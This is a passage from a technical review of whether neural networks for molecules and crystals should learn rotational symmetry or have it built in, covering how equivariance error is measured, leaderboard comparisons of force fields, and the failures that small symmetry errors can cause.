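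### Measuring a learned symmetry

To find out how much an unconstrained network f loses, researchers have to measure its equivariance error, most simply by sampling a rotation g and comparing f(gx) with g f(x). Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, sample several rotations of each input, run the network on each copy and rotate the predictions back. The mean is the network's group average, and the variance is the equivariance error.

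As with augmentation, the squared-error loss is the sum of the mean prediction's error and this variance. Dividing the variance by the loss gives the fraction of the loss that comes from imperfect symmetry. Five to ten rotations per molecule were enough for a stable estimate.

For example, suppose a network should double every arrow in the plane but instead sends (u, v) to (3u, 2v). For the arrow (1, 0), the correct answer is (2, 0). Rotating the arrow by an angle t, running the network and rotating the result back gives

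(2.5 + 0.5 cos 2t, −0.5 sin 2t).

Over all angles, these predictions form a circle of radius 0.5 around (2.5, 0). The mean is 0.5 from the correct answer, which adds 0.25 to the squared error. The spread around the mean adds another 0.25, so half of the loss is equivariance error. A test that used only half turns would miss it, because the predictions at 0 and 180 degrees are the same.

Gruver and colleagues (2023) used the Lie derivative, which measures the effect of very small transformations. For rotations, it is the rate at which the rotated-back prediction changes as the angle t moves away from zero. In the example, the derivative is (0, −1), a change of one unit per radian. For a smooth network, it is zero at every input exactly when the network is equivariant to all rotations, because small turns add up to large ones. It doesn't cover mirror reflections, which no sequence of small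 turns can produce.

### How quickly unconstrained networks learn rotation

Shen and colleagues tracked the percentage of loss from equivariance error in three networks trained on randomly rotated molecules.

| Network and task | Weights | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP, forces on atoms | 6 million | 0.1% | 0.006% at the end |
| Proteína, protein backbones | 60 million | below 1% | up to about 6%, depending on the noise level |
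| VoxMol, removing noise from 3D density maps | 111 million | 2%, down from 80% | 5–10% after 50,000 steps, below 5% at the end |

"Early" means within the first 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which can take minutes. Training set size barely affected the timing. With all 225,000 training structures, Proteína reached its low point 4% of the way through the first pass over the data. With about 200 structures, it needed a similar number of steps, which put the low point in the 53rd pass.

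Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. They measured the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, because a larger ratio makes gradient descent slower. The condition number for the equivariance part of the loss was about 1,000 times smaller than for the rest in EScAIP, 100 times smaller in Proteína and 10 times smaller in VoxMol. Learning rotation is therefore easier than learning the chemistry. The percentage later rose mostly because the models kept improving on the main task while the equivariance error levelled off. With only 500 or 5,000 molecules, however, EScAIP's equivariance error itself grew during training.

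Equivariance error can peak at a different stage when it is measured as a percentage of the loss. Vonessen and colleagues had measured the spread of Proteína's normalised predictions and found that symmetry was worst halfway between noise and finished structure. As a percentage of the loss, the error is largest 90% of the way to the finished structure, where the task is easier and the same spread makes up more of the loss.

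EScAIP's very low figure is partly due to its design. All its hidden features are invariant to rotation, so only the last layer, which has separate weights for the x, y and z directions, can break the symmetry. The force predictions are equivariant when the three sets of weights are equal. Proteína and VoxMol have no such structure, and they learned the symmetry just as quickly.

A nearly equivariant output also doesn't mean that the embeddings transform simply. For VoxMol, the researchers rotated the embedding of a molecule and compared it with the embedding of the rotated molecule. The median cosine similarity was 0.6, about the same as between different molecules. The embeddings were not invariant either, with a similarity of 0.64 between two orientations of one molecule and 0.58 between two different molecules. For Proteína, Shen and colleagues infer an approximately equivariant embedding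 from the nearly equivariant output, since only a linear layer separates the two. That inference is too strong, because a linear layer that produces three coordinates per atom ignores most directions in a large embedding, and those directions could change in any way under rotation.

#### What a small loss penalty implies

The study recommends whichever model reaches the lower held-out loss for a given amount of computation. Imperfect symmetry raises an unconstrained network's loss, while an equivariant network may train more slowly. If imperfect symmetry accounts for 2% of the loss, even a modest slowdown outweighs it. Under the scaling exponents fitted to unconstrained networks in the two main scaling studies, a network could make up that 2% with 8% to 15% more computation.

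This calculation treats an equivariant network as an unconstrained one with its equivariance error removed. But an equivariant architecture also computes different things in its hidden layers, which probably explains most of eSEN's lead in the molecular scaling study. The percentage measures how much an existing network would gain from perfect symmetry at its output, and a different architecture could gain more or less. Shen and colleagues also limit their advice to equivariant outputs such as forces. For invariant outputs such as energies, they consider symmetric architectures uncontroversial, because invariant features are fast to compute.

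### Force fields with and without built-in rotation

Orb-v3, from the company Orbital Materials, is an unconstrained force field trained with a symmetry penalty. Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025), in *Orb-v3*, call the penalty equigrad. If E is the predicted energy, r the atoms' positions and h the repeating cell of the crystal, the penalty uses

Δ = ∂E(rᵀR, hR)/∂G at G = 0, where R = exp(G − Gᵀ).

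For any three-by-three matrix G, this R is a rotation, and G = 0 gives no rotation. So Δ is the Lie derivative of the energy, the rate at which the energy changes as the atoms and the cell begin to rotate together. For an isolated molecule, it corresponds to the net torque that the predicted forces exert on the molecule, which should be zero. Training penalises the squared norm of Δ. Models that compute forces as the gradient of the energy already run the necessary backward pass, so the penalty takes no extra compute.

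To test the penalty, Rhodes and colleagues rotated 103 crystals at random and measured how much the predicted energy varied. The penalty reduced the variation about fivefold. The error in predicted thermal conductivity was almost the same, at 0.232 with the penalty and 0.222 without it. This comparison, which keeps the architecture fixed, suggests that the unpenalised network was already symmetric enough for that task.

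Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard, ranks force fields on inorganic crystals. Half of its combined score comes from identifying stable crystals (the F1 score, where 1 is perfect), 40% from thermal conductivity and 10% from the relaxed positions of atoms. Conductivity depends on how forces change as atoms move, so the conductivity score tests whether the predicted energy varies smoothly.

| Model | Rotational symmetry | Added | Combined score | F1 | Conductivity error | Weights (millions) |
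|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-OAM | Built in | March 2025 | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.170 | 30 |
| Orb v3 | Learned, with penalty | April 2025 | 0.861 | 0.905 | 0.210 | 26 |
| PET-OAM-XL | Learned, with augmentation | January 2026 | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.119 | 730 |
| EquiformerV3+DeNS-OAM | Built in | April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.931 | 0.118 | 30 |
| GRACE-3L-OAM-L | Built in | July 2026 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.121 | 42 |

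Both approaches have held first place. In February 2026, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* announced that PET-OAM-XL, a larger version of the unconstrained network PET, had reached the top position. EquiformerV3, an equivariant transformer, then overtook it. Mirror Physics' *A new AI architecture advancing the frontier of chemical simulation* reports that EquiformerV3 used less than a third of the training compute of the next-best methods.

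By November 2026, DPA-4.1-Max led the leaderboard with a score of 0.910, or 0.913 after extra training on crystal-vibration data. *DPA4* (2026), which introduced the DPA4 architecture, describes a network equivariant to rotations and translations. The review by Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, classifies Orb and PET as models that learn rotational symmetry. PET-OAM-XL, the higher-ranked of the two, is in eighth place.

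PET trails the leader by less than its age would predict. According to Lysogorskiy and colleagues, the gap between the best score and a perfect one has halved about every 1.45 years. PET-OAM-XL's gap was 0.102 in January. At that rate, a gap of that size would have shrunk to about 0.07 by the end of October, but the leader's was 0.087. Ten months of progress is therefore enough to explain PET's deficit, without assuming that having to learn the symmetry held it back.

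For molecules, the evidence is also mixed. In March 2026, Qu and colleagues reported that AllScAIP, which doesn't enforce rotational equivariance, had the best overall energy accuracy on the full OMol25 dataset. When they stretched or compressed molecules, its errors were about 90% lower than those of the next-best model, while those of the equivariant eSEN and its successor UMA grew sharply. AllScAIP lets every atom attend to every other, which helps with long-range forces whether or not a model enforces rotational equivariance. In June, the equivariant DPA4-Pro had lower energy and force errors than UMA-M-1.1 on OMol25 validation molecules. DPA4-Pro has 25 million weights, while UMA-M-1.1 has 1.4 billion and uses 50 million of them for any one input.

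### Why the leaderboard cannot isolate symmetry

These models differ in much more than symmetry, including their training data. Prophet, second on Matbench Discovery, trained on about 324 million structures, while most of its rivals trained on 113 million. The leaderboard also has a category that limits training to one smaller dataset, but comparisons there don't isolate the effect of symmetry either. In that category, Orb v2, an unconstrained model, scored 0.470, while DPA4-Pro scored 0.842. However, Orb v2 predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, which makes conductivity predictions much worse. An equivariant model that also predicts forces directly, eqV2 S, scored only 0.522.

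This second constraint, deriving forces from the energy, can matter more than rotational symmetry. The equivariant eqV2 M had a conductivity error of 1.771, compared with 0.210 for Orb v3, which is not constrained to be equivariant but derives its forces from the energy. A version of Orb v3 that predicts forces directly reached 0.348 after training on the energy-based version's predictions. Exact rotational symmetry is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good conductivity predictions.

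Speed depends heavily on software. *DPA4* reports that compiling the training code made it three times faster. The smaller DPA4-Plus matched EquiformerV3's score in the restricted category (0.829 against 0.830) with about a fifth of the training time and 11.9 times the inference speed. Both models are equivariant, so a tenfold speed difference between an equivariant and an unconstrained network may reflect the equivariant network's implementation.

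Lysogorskiy and colleagues argue that efficiency is no reason to give up exact symmetry. The slow step in many equivariant networks is multiplying irreducible blocks. The computation required used to grow with the fifth power of the highest block order, and newer methods reduce this to the third power. For blocks up to order 4, this change alone reduces the computation by a factor of 16. The three researchers hold equity in a company that provides services for their own equivariant models, but anyone can check the reduction mathematically. Bigi and colleagues, who built PET, found their unconstrained models faster than equivariant ones at similar accuracy, but they expect further tuning of either kind to shift the balance.

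Skill and effort are harder to measure. When Bigi and colleagues scaled PET up, they also changed its normalisation, activation function, atom feature size and learning schedule, so no one can attribute its rise to the absence of symmetry constraints. AlphaFold 3 likewise dropped built-in equivariance at the same time as it switched to diffusion and covered new kinds of molecule.

### Where approximate symmetry falls short

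Small symmetry errors can cause large failures when other software assumes exact symmetry. Phonopy, a program for calculating crystal vibrations, can save time by computing some atomic displacements and inferring others from the crystal's symmetry. With this shortcut, the conductivity error of Orb-v3 trained without the penalty rose from 0.222 to 0.868. When trained with the penalty, its error rose only from 0.232 to 0.365. An equivariant model, MACE-MPA, had an error of 0.412 either way. The fivefold gain in symmetry therefore reduced the error when the shortcut was used, although it made no difference in the ordinary calculation. Turning the shortcut off avoids the problem but requires computing more displacements.

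Relaxing a crystal, or finding its lowest-energy shape, can also break its symmetry. Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax 256,963 crystal structures. Symmetry-detection software found the original symmetry in 70% of the relaxed structures at a strict tolerance of 0.01 ångströms and in 88% at 0.1 ångströms. For the version of PET that predicts forces directly, the figures were 16% and 81%. Most of the distortions were thus tiny, but an automated workflow using the strict tolerance would misclassify many of the crystals.

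Titanium shows a larger effect. In its body-centred cubic crystal form, the atoms sit at an unstable balance point at low temperature. An equivariant model can't give a symmetric input an asymmetric output, so it predicts exactly zero force there and the crystal never moves. PET's small errors push the crystal off the balance point, and it relaxes to a different, more stable structure. This may be useful when searching for stable materials, but anyone studying the cubic form would have to remove the force components that break its symmetry. Averaging PET's predictions over rotations delayed the change but did not prevent it.

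Long molecular simulations are the most demanding case. Each step covers about a femtosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps, each starting from the result of the last. A consistent error, such as a preference for one orientation, can build up over those steps even if it is too small to affect a benchmark. Bigi and colleagues recommend rotating the whole structure at random before each step, which prevents systematic long-run errors and adds negligible computation.

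Random rotation doesn't fix every problem in long simulations. When Rhodes and colleagues simulated a system whose total energy should stay constant, the energy drifted with three of the four Orb-v3 versions. The version that didn't drift derives its forces from the energy and doesn't limit the number of neighbours per atom. The other three predict forces directly, make predictions that jump slightly when an atom's list of neighbours changes, or both. These faults are unrelated to rotation, so an equivariant network with the same faults would drift too.
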